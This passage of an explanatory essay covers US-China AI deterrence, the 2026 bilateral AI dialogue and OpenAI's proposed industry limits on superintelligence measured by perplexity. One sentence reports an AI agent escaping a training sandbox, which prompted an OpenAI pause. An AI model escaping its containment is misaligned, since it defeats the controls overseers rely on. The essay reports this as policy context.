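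They still want the United States to compete. Their strategy combines deterrence, keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile states, and building more chips at home. Title III could help with domestic chip production.

Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know roughly how advanced the other's AI is, which is harder to detect than a missile launch. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether its processors are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. If progress became very fast, a rival might have only weeks to notice and act. A mistaken attack on an ordinary data centre could also start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Nuclear deterrence worked partly because neither side could stop the other from retaliating, whereas this kind would require each side to be willing to strike first.

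### If only one side holds back

The strongest reply to all these critics is that restraint by one side may give the lead to a less careful rival. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this. Suppose one developer leads by 0.3 and enmity between the rivals (e) is 0.5, so that the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6. If it pauses long enough for its rival to get ahead by 0.1, the rival will choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster will double from 40 to 80 per cent.

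Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose restraint even when both sides promise it. They argue that countries are investing so much in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power, and that this would also tempt them to cheat. Cheating, in their view, would be easier to hide than a field of missile silos. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers by experts in AI and security, also describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI. It includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

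This reply is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a weaker one against a short pause, because a leader can pause briefly and still be ahead. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but it remained one of the leading companies.

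The reply also assumes that the other side would be less careful. At the September summit in Washington, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, while Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Statements like Xi's are easy to make, and Chinese companies release powerful models that nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. But Americans who want to race because they think China is reckless should have evidence that it is.

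### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed under Trump in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the two governments had just held a dialogue on AI, while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The two countries also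 agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. A channel for discussing incidents could still be valuable. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, officials could use the channel to explain, before anyone retaliated, that the break-in was an accident. But such a channel does not limit what either country builds.

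Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails", but Trump gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November 2026 that this did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

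The record is thin, but it is some evidence that cooperation is possible. It also resembles the early stages of nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but agreed to limit their missiles only in 1972, when both could count the other's launchers by satellite. Nobody yet has an equally good way to check what a rival's AI can do.

### Limits agreed between companies

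On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the leaders of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep building AI without losing control of it. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind.

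They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and companies could use it to compare their models on the same text.

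The measure is less useful for judging danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026) published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. That can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

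Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Competitors who agreed to hold back a product might also break antitrust law, unless they had a voluntary agreement under Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Officials would first have to find that an agreement to limit AI served national defence, and no one has tried to use the act this way.

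An agreement among American companies to stop at a limit would not bind the Chinese makers of Kimi. At the present gap, the American companies could stay at the limit for about three months before a Chinese model that anyone can download caught up with their public models. To stay there longer without losing their lead, they would need Chinese companies to accept the same limit.
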